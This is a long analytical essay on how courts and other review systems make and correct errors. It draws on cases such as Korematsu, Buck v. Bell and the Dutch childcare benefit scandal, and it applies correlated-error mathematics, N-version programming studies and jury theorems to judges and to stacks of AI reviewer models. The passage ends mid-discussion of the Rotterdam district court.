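During the Second World War, the army ordered people of Japanese ancestry, many of them American citizens, to leave parts of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu stayed, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for disobeying the order. Fisher writes in the POGO article that the Court had no evidence of disloyalty and deferred to the government's claims. One came from General John DeWitt, who considered Japanese Americans part of "an enemy race". The Justice Department also said that Japanese Americans in California had signaled to enemy submarines. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had denied this,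 but the government withheld their denials from the courts.

In 1984, after researchers found documents revealing the deception, a federal trial court vacated, or canceled, Korematsu's conviction. This corrected his case, but the 1944 decision remained a precedent because a trial court cannot overrule the Supreme Court. Congress passed a law in 1988 that paid restitution to Japanese Americans, but the law did not overrule the decision either.

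The Court had made two mistakes that needed different remedies. It had accepted false facts, largely through the government's fault, and a trial judge could deal with that once the documents came to light. It had also deferred to the military on thin evidence. Honest officials would have prevented the first mistake, but a sincere general with the same prejudices might still have won under the same rule of deference.

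The Supreme Court did not disown *Korematsu* until *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a case about President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", which means that the Court erred in 1944, not just that values have since changed. The withheld evidence, which Justice Sotomayor mentioned in her dissent, supports that description because it already existed in 1944. Roberts also wrote that *Korematsu* had "nothing to do with this case", which makes his rejection of it dicta, like Sutherland's remark about the sole organ. Lower courts are very unlikely to ignore the rejection, but it came after 74 years, too late to change anything for Korematsu himself.

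### Opinions that change after publication

The footnote in *Kennedy* was an unusually public example of the Court's regular practice of revising published opinions. Lazarus showed in *The (Non)Finality of Supreme Court Opinions* (2014) that justices had done this throughout the Court's history. Each new opinion carried a notice that it was "subject to formal revision", and the Court treated only the bound volumes of its reports as final. The volume containing *Kennedy* came out in 2013, five years after the decision.

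Many revisions corrected spelling or citations, but some changed the substance. The most extreme case was *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. Chief Justice Taney added about eighteen pages to his opinion between announcing the decision and publishing the opinion months later. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill*, a 1964 civil rights case, the justices misdated a century-old ruling and relied heavily on the wrong date. After the journalist John MacKenzie wrote about the mistake, the official who publishes the Court's opinions told him that the text would be revised.

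Lazarus found that the Court did little to show readers what it had changed in a given case, so a lawyer could quote a sentence that a justice had since removed. The lack of openness also makes the Court's error rate harder to study, because anyone who reads only the final version won't know that the original contained a mistake.

A judgment stays final despite these revisions. It takes legal effect as soon as the Court announces it, even though the wording of the opinion can change for years afterward. The justices can therefore correct a mistaken reason while leaving the result in place, as they did for Louisiana.

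### Fisher's objection

In *The Claim of Judicial Finality*, Fisher rejects the idea that the Court's constitutional rulings are final until the Court overrules them or the country amends the Constitution. He argues that Congress, presidents, states, scholars and the public also interpret the Constitution, and that elected officials remain free to adopt policies directly contrary to a ruling.

His best example is child labor. Congress passed a law against it in 1916, using its power over trade between states, and the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. In 1938 Congress passed another child-labor law based on the same power. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the justices unanimously upheld it and said that nothing in the Constitution supported the earlier decision.

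This is good evidence that political pressure can bring a rule back before the Court. But the 1938 law survived because the justices upheld it, so the Court still made the final decision. The delays were also long, with 23 years between the two child-labor rulings. Fisher's successes are all errors that somebody eventually recognized, so we can't tell from them how many errors went unnoticed. None of this restored what the losing parties had lost in the meantime. The *Reynolds* families could not get the 1953 decision reopened even after they obtained the accident report.

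Political resistance can also target correct decisions. The states that passed new death penalty laws are challenging *Kennedy* roughly as Congress challenged *Hammer*. If they persuade the Court to overrule *Kennedy*, the Court will have corrected a mistake only if the 2008 decision was wrong. Otherwise, it will have made a new one.

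## Independent and correlated errors between reviewers

In *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, lawyers with different employers and the justices all overlooked the same military law. A second or third reader catches what the first missed only if they make mistakes on different cases, and using separate people doesn't guarantee that.

### Independent people and independent errors

Two reviewers' errors are independent if learning that one of them missed a fault doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. Suppose each of the two models that review drug reports misses 10 percent of the false ones. If their errors are independent, the second model also misses 10 percent of the false reports that the first one missed. If it misses half of those, the errors are correlated. Only false reports count here, because two good reviewers will agree on most sound reports by both being right.

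In everyday use, independence concerns people, organizations and interests. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that professional codes require auditors to be free of compromising interests and relationships. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, describes technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, objects that two organizations can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots because they license the same AI model. Financial independence removes a reviewer's motive for hiding faults without improving the reviewer's ability to find them.

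Two honest strangers can also make the same mistake. If two pharmacists who have never met check a prescription against the same misprinted handbook, both will approve the wrong dose. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but their votes can still be correlated because they saw the same evidence or share the same concepts (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Conversely, two employees of one company can make nearly independent errors if one recalculates a report's figures and the other calls the hospital that supplied them.

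Ghanem adds that independence is a property of a pair of reviewers, so a reviewer may share blind spots with one colleague but not another. A person who reads a model's verdict before forming an opinion also loses some independence from that model. The same could happen to an arbiter that sees the reviewers' comments before it decides.

### The chance that two reviewers both miss

Give each reviewer a score of 1 for missing a false report and 0 for catching it. If both have the miss rate p, each score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Independent reviewers would both miss with probability p². The covariance of the two scores is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds p², and dividing it by the variance gives the correlation, ρ (rho). Rearranging gives:

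P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of false reports and their errors are independent, 1 percent get past both. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises this to 2.8 percent. At a correlation of 1 it reaches 10 percent, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

If the reviewers have different miss rates, pA and pB, the formula becomes:

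P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

If one reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and another misses 30 percent, both miss the same error 3 percent of the time when their misses are independent, and about 7.1 percent of the time when the correlation is 0.3. The two can't jointly miss more than the better reviewer misses alone, so the joint figure can't exceed 10 percent and the correlation can't exceed about 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum, and the weaker reviewer would catch almost nothing that the better one missed.

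Reviewers' errors can also be negatively correlated, when each reviewer is good at catching what the other misses. Ghanem cites work by the software theorists Littlewood and Miller showing that forcing developers to use different methods can, in principle, make their programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For larger groups, a common summary is the effective number of reviewers, which comes from survey sampling. Suppose n reviewers have the same miss rate and every pair has the correlation ρ. The share of them that misses a fault varies from case to case, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For independent reviewers, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

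effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 independent ones, and ten count as 1.8. Adding more reviewers can never raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

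### A common cause that defeats every reviewer

These formulas don't explain why errors coincide. Reliability engineers use a model with an explicit common cause, which Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to AI auditors. With probability γ (gamma), something defeats all the reviewers at once. In the drug example, every model might have learned the same false figure from a retracted paper. Otherwise, each reviewer misses independently with probability q. The miss rate of one reviewer and the chance that all k reviewers miss are then:

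p = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(all k miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of false reports, and a common cause defeats everyone on 5 percent of them. Then q is about 0.053. Out of 10,000 false reports, these numbers would get past every tier:

| Tiers | Independent errors | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 500 |

Three independent tiers let through 0.1 percent of false reports, but three tiers with the common cause let through about 5.0 percent. In the second case, the third tier stops only 25 more reports, and adding more tiers cannot bring the number let through below 500.

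In this model ρ equals γ(1 − q)/p, which is about 0.47 here, so three reviewers count as about 1.5 independent ones. Even that overstates the protection a review stack gives, because the effective number describes how much the reviewers' average judgment varies, whereas a false report escapes only if all of them miss it. With 1.5 independent reviewers, about 3 percent of false reports would escape. In the model 5 percent escape, the rate expected from only about 1.3 independent reviewers.

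In this example, half of each reviewer's misses come from the common cause, a share engineers call the beta factor. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the expected beta factor under an international safety standard is roughly 0.5 to 5 percent for electronic systems with diverse components.

Adding one reviewer unaffected by the common cause can catch more false reports than adding any number who are affected by it. If the third reviewer misses 10 percent of false reports independently of the other two, the three together let through 53 of the 10,000 instead of 501. Even if the third reviewer misses 30 percent, they let through only 158.

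The correlation alone doesn't determine whether such a floor exists. Suppose instead that 19 percent of false reports are hard, that each reviewer independently misses about 53 percent of those, and that no reviewer misses an easy one. The miss rate and correlation are again 10 percent and 0.47, but three tiers let through 277 of the 10,000 and ten tiers let through only 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the correlation between pairs of reviewers limits how high the floor can be but doesn't determine its level. To predict what a fourth tier would add, a company also needs to know how often three reviewers all miss the same report.

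### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers encountered correlated errors long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write their own version of a program from the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority produce. If the versions fail independently, failures of the whole system should be extremely rare.

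Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

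The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The common faults the researchers had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap.

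Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Yet this mistake caused only eight coincident failures, in which more than one version failed on the same input. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. Two reviewers could similarly miss the same false report for different reasons, so comparing their explanations might not reveal that their errors are correlated.

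Advocates of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually for the experiment to be a fair test. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA study of 20 programs had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, even though its development method was close to one the critics had used themselves.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single version failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, and a group of three failed about 40 times. Based on the versions' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed about once if failures had been independent.

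Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote from the same specification, and also found substantial common failures. Groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, a much smaller improvement than with the students' programs. They traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for any of theirs.

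### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who work separately can produce programs that fail together. They assign each input a difficulty, θ (theta), which is the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their versions fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

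P(both fail) = p² + the variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody copied anyone else. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected from independent coins.

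A low failure rate therefore doesn't imply independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures. If errors were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the difficulty they assumed, it takes 17 versions to reach that rate. They had no measurements of difficulty, so the example shows only how large the gap between independent and correlated errors could be.

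Differences in difficulty also limit what a company can achieve by removing shared causes. Two reviewers with different training, tools and employers may still miss the same error because it is hard to see. The medical coding error that all of Zietsman's models missed may have been hard to see in this way, or the models may have learned from the same incomplete sources. The number of misses can't distinguish these explanations.

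Ghanem extends the reasoning to a writer and a checker. For each task, let b be the chance that the writer makes an error and t the chance that the checker would miss it. Then:

P(an error escapes) = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to be weakest on the tasks where the writer makes the most errors. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's errors by its miss rate on errors someone else planted. A ratio above 1 means the checker misses a larger share of the writer's errors than of the planted ones.

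### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the example stack, a false report gets through only if every reviewer misses it. A court decides by vote, so its decision is wrong if a majority of its judges are wrong. The classic argument for large groups is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors all have the same chance of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, among juries with an odd number of members, larger ones are more likely to reach the right majority decision, and their accuracy approaches 100 percent as they grow. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a jury of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a jury of 101 about 98 percent.

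Correlation removes that guarantee. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyze a committee whose members' judgments have a shared component. If each member is right 80 percent of the time and the scores underlying their yes-or-no votes have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 12 percent of the time. (This correlation is between scores, not votes, so it is not the same as ρ above.) As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size does no better than a single member.

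A large jury can even be less accurate than a single juror. Suppose jurors are always right in 40 percent of cases, and in the rest, the hard cases, each has only a 40 percent chance of being right. A single juror is then right 64 percent of the time overall, which is above the 50 percent threshold in Condorcet's theorem. But a very large jury almost always votes for the wrong answer in the hard cases, so it is right only about 40 percent of the time overall.

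The jurors' errors in this example are independent within the hard cases, but the jurors do worse there than a coin toss. Across all cases they are right more often than wrong, but their errors are correlated because a wrong vote is a sign of a hard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between the theorem's two main assumptions. It proposes assuming only that jurors' accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. Larger juries are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100 percent.

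### Jurors who share the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show where that limit lies for an ordinary jury. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors reasonably conclude that the person was there. Adding jurors won't help, because they will all see the same hair. If an observer knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, they would expect the eleventh to do the same, because the evidence was probably misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the observer could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

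In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Jurors make independent errors in interpreting the evidence, and each is more likely than not to reach the conclusion an ideal observer would reach. The majority of a large enough jury will almost certainly reach that conclusion too. But an ideal observer can be wrong if the evidence is misleading, so as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth.

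Suppose the evidence points to the correct verdict in 90 percent of cases, and each juror interprets it correctly 80 percent of the time. One juror is right 74 percent of the time, including cases where the juror misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the correct verdict. A majority of three jurors is right about 82 percent of the time, and larger juries approach 90 percent but never exceed it. Dietrich and List conclude that even a unanimous jury of ten million might be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

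Dietrich and List accept that Condorcet's result could hold if each additional juror brought a new and independent piece of evidence. The law usually forbids jurors to look for new evidence, and appeals judges largely have to work from the record. But the company with the drug report is free to have one reviewer check the clinical trial's original data instead of rereading the same sources and notes.

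## Shared evidence, training, ideology and era as causes of common error

In Dietrich and List's model, jurors share only their evidence. Judges on different courts may also share training, a political outlook and the beliefs of their time. Any of these can be a common cause of error at several tiers of review, and each needs a different test to detect it.

### How a false record travels upward

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilize inmates with supposedly hereditary conditions, including "feeblemindedness", a loose label for low intelligence. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, wanted the courts to approve the law before he used it. For the test case, *Buck v. Bell*, the Colony chose 18-year-old Carrie Buck. A Charlottesville court had committed her at her foster parents' request after she became pregnant. She said their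 nephew had raped her.

At the trial that November, the Colony's lawyer, Aubrey Strode, tried to prove that Buck came from a defective family and would have defective children. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reports that most of his witnesses had no firsthand knowledge of her. One expert, Harry Laughlin, was a leader of eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. He had never examined Buck and based his opinion on a description Priddy had mailed him. Priddy then testified as well, so the two men's testimony came from a single source.

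Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. He could have produced her school records, which showed that she reached the sixth grade in five years and that a teacher rated her conduct and lessons "very good". The city's marriage register would have undercut Priddy's claim that Buck was probably illegitimate.

Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose. Whitehead and Strode had been friends since boyhood, and Whitehead had sat on the Colony's board, where he authorized Priddy's sterilization requests. The strongest evidence is in the board's minutes for December 1925, which record that Whitehead and Strode appeared together and advised the board, Buck's opponent, that the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

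Two more courts then relied on the false picture of Buck. Under the 1924 law, the trial court could hear new evidence, but Virginia's Supreme Court of Appeals had to work from the trial record. It affirmed in November 1925. Whitehead's brief to the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that Buck was feebleminded, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, so neither side disputed it. The justices affirmed 8 to 1 in May 1927. In the majority opinion, which Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (May 2, 1927)* reprints, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes repeated the trial court's findings as facts and considered only whether the Constitution allowed the operation.

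Three courts ruled against Buck, but only the trial court could have considered her school records. A fourth court would not have helped unless it could look outside the trial record. A false record usually comes to light when someone compares it with a source the parties did not supply, as Lombardo did with the school registers and researchers did with the government's files in *Korematsu*.

### A course that almost half of federal judges took

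Judges who read different records can still make the same error if they have all learned the same mistaken idea. The best evidence that training changes judges' decisions comes from the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course that ran from 1976 to 1998. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) found that almost half of federal judges had attended, including many Democratic appointees. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the funding. The lecturers included liberal economists, but one regular instructor recalled that the organizers confined them to unfamiliar topics.

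Judges who chose to attend may have differed from those who never did, so Ash and colleagues compared judges who attended in different years. Suppose one judge took the course in 1980 and another in 1984. If only the first judge's decisions changed after 1980, the course is a likely reason. The organizers admitted judges in order of application, and for about a decade they had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the first judge's decisions are unlikely to have changed because the cases did.

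Ash and colleagues applied this method to about 200,000 appeals cases and a million criminal sentences. After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations, though this effect faded in the long run. They also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies, whose regulations early law-and-economics scholars had often criticized. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller for drug crimes and could have been due to chance. This difference may reflect the teaching of Milton Friedman, who lectured on the course and wanted to legalize drugs.

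The result for the agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In some versions of the analysis, attendees' votes were already changing in the three years before the course, so some of them may have signed up because their views were shifting. The effects on language and agency votes also disappear when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of to each judge in each year. The study can measure only short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too.

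Trial judges, appeals judges and future Supreme Court justices all took the course. By the late 1990s, about half of appeals cases had at least one attendee on the panel, so a defendant sentenced by one attendee could easily come before another on appeal. Researchers could test directly for correlated decisions by checking whether panels with attendees reverse fellow attendees less often than they reverse other trial judges.

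The harsher sentences may have been right. But early law and economics taught that severe punishment can make up for a low chance of catching offenders, and Ash and colleagues note that later research suggests swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severity does. If the later research is correct, judges at every tier who learned the earlier lesson would have erred in the same direction. That lesson is only a possible explanation for the harsher sentences, because the course did not emphasize criminal law.

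### Whether common training makes judges better

One objection is that common training makes judges competent. Judges need to know the rules of evidence, and lawyers can predict a ruling only if judges reason in similar ways. The judges who took the Manne course also valued it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organizers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". A 2011 study by Baye and Wright, cited by Ash and colleagues, found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training.

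Fewer appeals could mean that the decisions were better, or that parties had less reason to expect a different view from appeals judges who had taken the same course. Other signs of quality are mixed. Trial judges who attended seem to have become more likely to be promoted to an appeals court, at least under Republican presidents, but those presidents may have been rewarding conservative rulings rather than skill. Later courts cited the attendees' opinions no more often than before, and the attendees used no more statistical language, despite Ginsburg's praise for the lessons on regression.

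Still, much of the objection is right. Training is meant to make judges agree on correct answers. The harm comes from agreement on wrong ones, and a course can reduce each judge's errors while making the remaining ones more likely to coincide. Suppose two tiers of review each miss 20 percent of errors independently, so 4 percent get past both. If a course halves each tier's miss rate to 10 percent but gives their misses a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5 percent get past both instead of 4 percent.

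Halving each tier's miss rate would have made the course worthwhile if the correlation had stayed below one third. If the course had cut each tier's miss rate to below 4 percent, it would have been worthwhile at any correlation, because two tiers can't both miss more errors than one of them misses alone. Good training can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes judges share many more of their errors, but improving individual judges doesn't always improve the whole system.

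Predictable law also requires less uniformity than the objection assumes. Lawyers need judges to agree on the rules, but not to share one theory of what deters crime or whether intelligence is inherited, since the parties can bring evidence on such questions. Nobody knows in advance which of these theories is wrong, so a court system that teaches one to all its judges should test it against something outside the course, such as data on whether longer sentences reduced crime.

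### Shared party and shared values

A trial judge and an appeals judge with the same politics may both accept a weak argument because its conclusion suits their politics. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., argued that this rarely matters because the law decides most appeals.

Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, examined about 650,000 appeals decisions since 1985. The party of the presidents who appointed the judges helped predict the outcome in types of cases that make up more than 90 percent of them. Panels with more Democratic appointees ruled more often for the litigant that seemed weaker, such as an individual facing an institution. In civil cases between apparently equal litigants, these panels deferred less to the trial court.

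These results concern a single level of review, but correlated error requires a link between two. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2025) looked for that link in more than 400,000 appeals. In published decisions after 2000, a panel whose three members were all nominees of one party was 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge from the other party than one from its own party. That is a modest difference, given an overall reversal rate of 37 percent in these cases. The panel's makeup mattered more, since replacing three Republican nominees with three Democratic ones raised the reversal rate for Republican-nominated trial judges by more than 13 percentage points.

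Earlier studies had found no effect when judges in different tiers shared a party, but those studies used much smaller or narrower sets of cases. Cohen and Dehejia also found the effect among appeals judges who took office before 2000, so newer and more partisan appointments cannot fully explain it.

Neither study had an independent measure of which decisions were correct. A panel that upholds a trial judge of its own party may be leaving an error in place, or a panel from the other party may be reversing a sound decision. Judges of the same party may also agree because they share values rather than because they make the same mistake. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, gives the example of bail. A strict judge will jail some people who would have committed no crime, a lenient judge will release some who go on to commit one, and the choice between them depends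 on which error seems worse.

Suppose two judges both correctly estimate that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of committing a crime if released. One jails anyone above 20 percent and the other anyone above 40 percent, so they disagree without either making a factual mistake. If the stricter judge's politics lead to an estimate of 60 percent for such defendants, that estimate is wrong, and data on what similar defendants did after release can show it. A trial judge and an appeals panel that both make this overestimate share an error, while a judge and panel that both use the 20 percent threshold share a value. *Man and machine* cites experiments and court data in which ideology distorted how judges assessed evidence and precedents, so at least some of the agreement among judges of the same party probably involves error.

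Cohen and Dehejia found similar effects in cases with and without ideological content. They infer that panels show some favoritism toward trial judges from their own party, beyond any agreement on legal philosophy. A panel that affirms for that reason isn't checking the decision properly. But Cohen's earlier results weaken this inference, because if party predicts outcomes in nearly every kind of case, a panel in a seemingly neutral dispute may still be reacting to the ruling rather than to the judge who made it.

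Party differences among judges give the courts some variety. A Republican panel may catch an error that appealed to a Democratic trial judge, and vice versa. This variety does not protect against a mistaken belief that both parties hold.

### What the judges believed in 1927

Many Americans in the 1920s shared a belief in eugenics. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, it attracted progressives who wanted to improve society through science, and it also lent support to white supremacy. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes accepted the Virginia legislature's statement that heredity plays an important part in insanity and low intelligence, and he compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination. He ended his account of Buck, her mother and her daughter by writing that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The press widely praised the decision.

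The record was one-sided, but it contained problems that a skeptical reader might have noticed. Buck's foster parents said that they had seen signs of her "peculiarity" since birth, although she had come to live with them at three or four. Even Priddy had placed Buck and her mother in a milder category than "imbecile" on the intelligence scale then in use, so Holmes's most famous line contradicted the evidence in front of him. Whitehead's collusion can't explain why the higher courts missed these problems. A belief that made the Colony's story seem plausible explains this better, though haste could have had the same effect.

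Lombardo warns against explaining the case by the popularity of eugenics alone, and the conduct of Buck's lawyer supports him. The poor trial record and the shared belief in eugenics reinforced each other. Judges who doubted eugenics would have had more reason to ask why nobody had testified for Buck, and her school records might have shown even judges who believed in it that the law did not apply to her. Better evidence about Buck would not necessarily have defeated the law, because the Colony could have chosen another patient for its test.

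The justices eventually saw an argument against the science. After the decision provoked protests, Whitehead asked for a rehearing, arguing that competent medical authorities denied the benefits of sterilization. The Court refused in October 1927, and the Colony's new superintendent sterilized Buck nine days later. The Court almost never grants a rehearing, so the refusal is weak evidence of what the justices thought about the science. The Court has never overruled the decision, and Virginia sterilized about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972.

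To avoid judging the past by present-day views, a fair test of whether this was an error of the era uses only what people knew, or could have found out, before the decision. Buck's teachers had filled in the school registers years before the trial. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* reports that state courts had already ruled against sterilization laws and that supporters of eugenics hoped the Supreme Court would override those courts. Some of those rulings concerned missing legal safeguards, but Lombardo cites commentators who found that state judges had also seriously questioned the science. In September 1926, a publication of Virginia's own State Board of Public Welfare condemned sterilization and the eugenic argument for it.

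Other evidence fails this test or is weaker. Buck's daughter made her school's honor roll in 1931, which helps show that the courts were wrong about the family but came too late for the judges to consider. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons. Historians usually attribute his vote to his Catholic faith, so his dissent does not show that he doubted the science.

The charge of projecting present views backward has more force against a purely moral criticism. Many people in 1927 thought that a state could rightly sterilize someone with a hereditary disability, and school records can't refute that principle. Calling the principle an error means criticizing the values of the time, and Scavuzzo would class it as an error *of* the practice. But the order against Buck also depended on a factual finding that she was feebleminded and would probably pass the condition on. Evidence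 that could have refuted that finding was available in Charlottesville before the trial.

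## A highest court that imposed its error on the courts below

In *Buck v. Bell*, a false account of one woman passed upward from the trial court to the justices. An error can also spread downward, when the lower courts all apply a highest court's mistaken rule. Lower courts that follow the highest court apply the rule whether or not their judges agree with it, so their decisions add little evidence that the rule is correct beyond the highest court's own opinion. Someone who counts the decisions may still conclude that many judges have examined the rule and found it correct.

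The company with the drug reports could create the same problem by telling its reviewer models to follow the arbiter's past verdicts. If the arbiter once accepted an unsound statistical method, the reviewers would start passing reports that used it, and the arbiter would see fewer objections to the method.

The Dutch childcare benefit cases are a well-documented example, partly because the court responsible later investigated itself. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (Raad van State) is the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands. From 2011 until October 2019, it approved a rule that made many parents repay far more than they had failed to account for.

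### The all-or-nothing rule

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid working parents an allowance toward the cost of childcare. The amount depends on their income, and parents must pay the rest. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance, based on the parents' estimate and with little checking, and often asked for proof years later. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid the full cost of a year's childcare lost their right to any allowance for that year, so they had to repay the whole advance.

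An annex to Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Division's report on its own conduct, gives the amounts in several cases. In one, the parents received €15,937 in each of 2014 and 2015. The annex compares what they owed under the all-or-nothing rule with what they would have owed if they had only had to repay the part they couldn't account for.

| Year | Advance | Accounted for | Repayment, all or nothing | Repayment, proportionate |
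|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €15,937 | €13,763 | €15,937 | €2,174 |
| 2015 | €15,937 | €7,921 | €15,937 | €8,016 |

Over the two years, the parents owed €31,874 under the all-or-nothing rule and would have owed €10,190 under the proportionate one. The difference, €21,684, is the amount they could account for. The all-or-nothing rule therefore added most to the debts of parents who had accounted for nearly everything, and nothing to the debts of parents with no proof at all. In a 2011 case, parents could account for only €1,600 of about €60,000, so the rule added just €1,600 to their debt.

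### A strict rule from the worst cases

A parent who disagreed with the tax authority could first file an objection with the authority, then appeal to one of eleven district courts, and finally to the Division. By the end of 2010 the Division had ruled in only 22 childcare cases. Its first rulings on allowances that the authority had cut to zero came in 2011 and 2012 and concerned parents who had no proof of payment. Some cases from this period involved fraud, including fraud by childcare agencies that had applied for allowances in parents' names.

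The Division accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law. In doing so, according to Raad van State, its judges gave weight to the fight against fraud and to parliament's deliberate omission of a general hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions when the law was unfair in practice. The Council of State's separate advisory division had warned parliament that a scheme on this scale needed such a clause, but the government ignored the warning.

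From late 2012 the Division regularly applied the rule to parents who could prove part of their costs, and from 2015 the unproven part was often even smaller. The judges had adopted the rule in cases where it made little or no difference to what parents owed, but in these later cases the difference was very large.

Between 2008 and 2020, the Division handled 1,875 childcare appeals and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 of those rulings concerned allowances cut to zero. Not all of these were wrong, since parents who could prove nothing would also have lost under a proportionate rule. But the Division's rule affected many more parents, because the tax authority also applied it to those who never went to court. In 2018 the Division dealt with 125 childcare appeals, while about 630,000 parents received the allowance.

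### The district court that disagreed

Dutch law has no formal doctrine of binding precedent like the American one, so a district court can depart from the Division's case law, though it risks reversal on appeal.

The district court in Rotterdam took that risk in 2013 and 2014, when it ruled that parents should repay in proportion to what they had failed to prove. When parents won in the lower courts, the tax authority appealed, and the Division overruled the decisions that conflicted with its own reading, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by a panel of constitutional experts at the request of the Dutch parliament.

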